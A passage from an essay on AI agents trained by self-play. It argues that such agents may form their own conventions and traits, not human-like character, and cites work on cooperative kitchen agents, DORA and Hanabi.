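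The best reply is that these roles are parts of one strategy for earning a shared reward, whereas the characters in human text want different things. Self-play also tends to reduce variety, because each agent settles on a convention that works with copies of itself. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' varied kitchens still settled on such conventions. Someone defending the opposing case could answer that researchers have not yet tried hard enough, and that they could train a single network to play many agents with different rewards. It is not yet known whether such a network would carry a trait from one kind of situation into another.

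Even if this worked, the repertoire would probably not be human. DORA's strategy differed radically from human play, and the Hanabi agents made little use of a kind of hint that people rely on. Byrnes could therefore be right that such agents lack human tendencies, even if they have their own repertoire. A developer who shaped such an agent with a few examples might change its behavior broadly, but knowledge of human character would help little in predicting which traits would change together.
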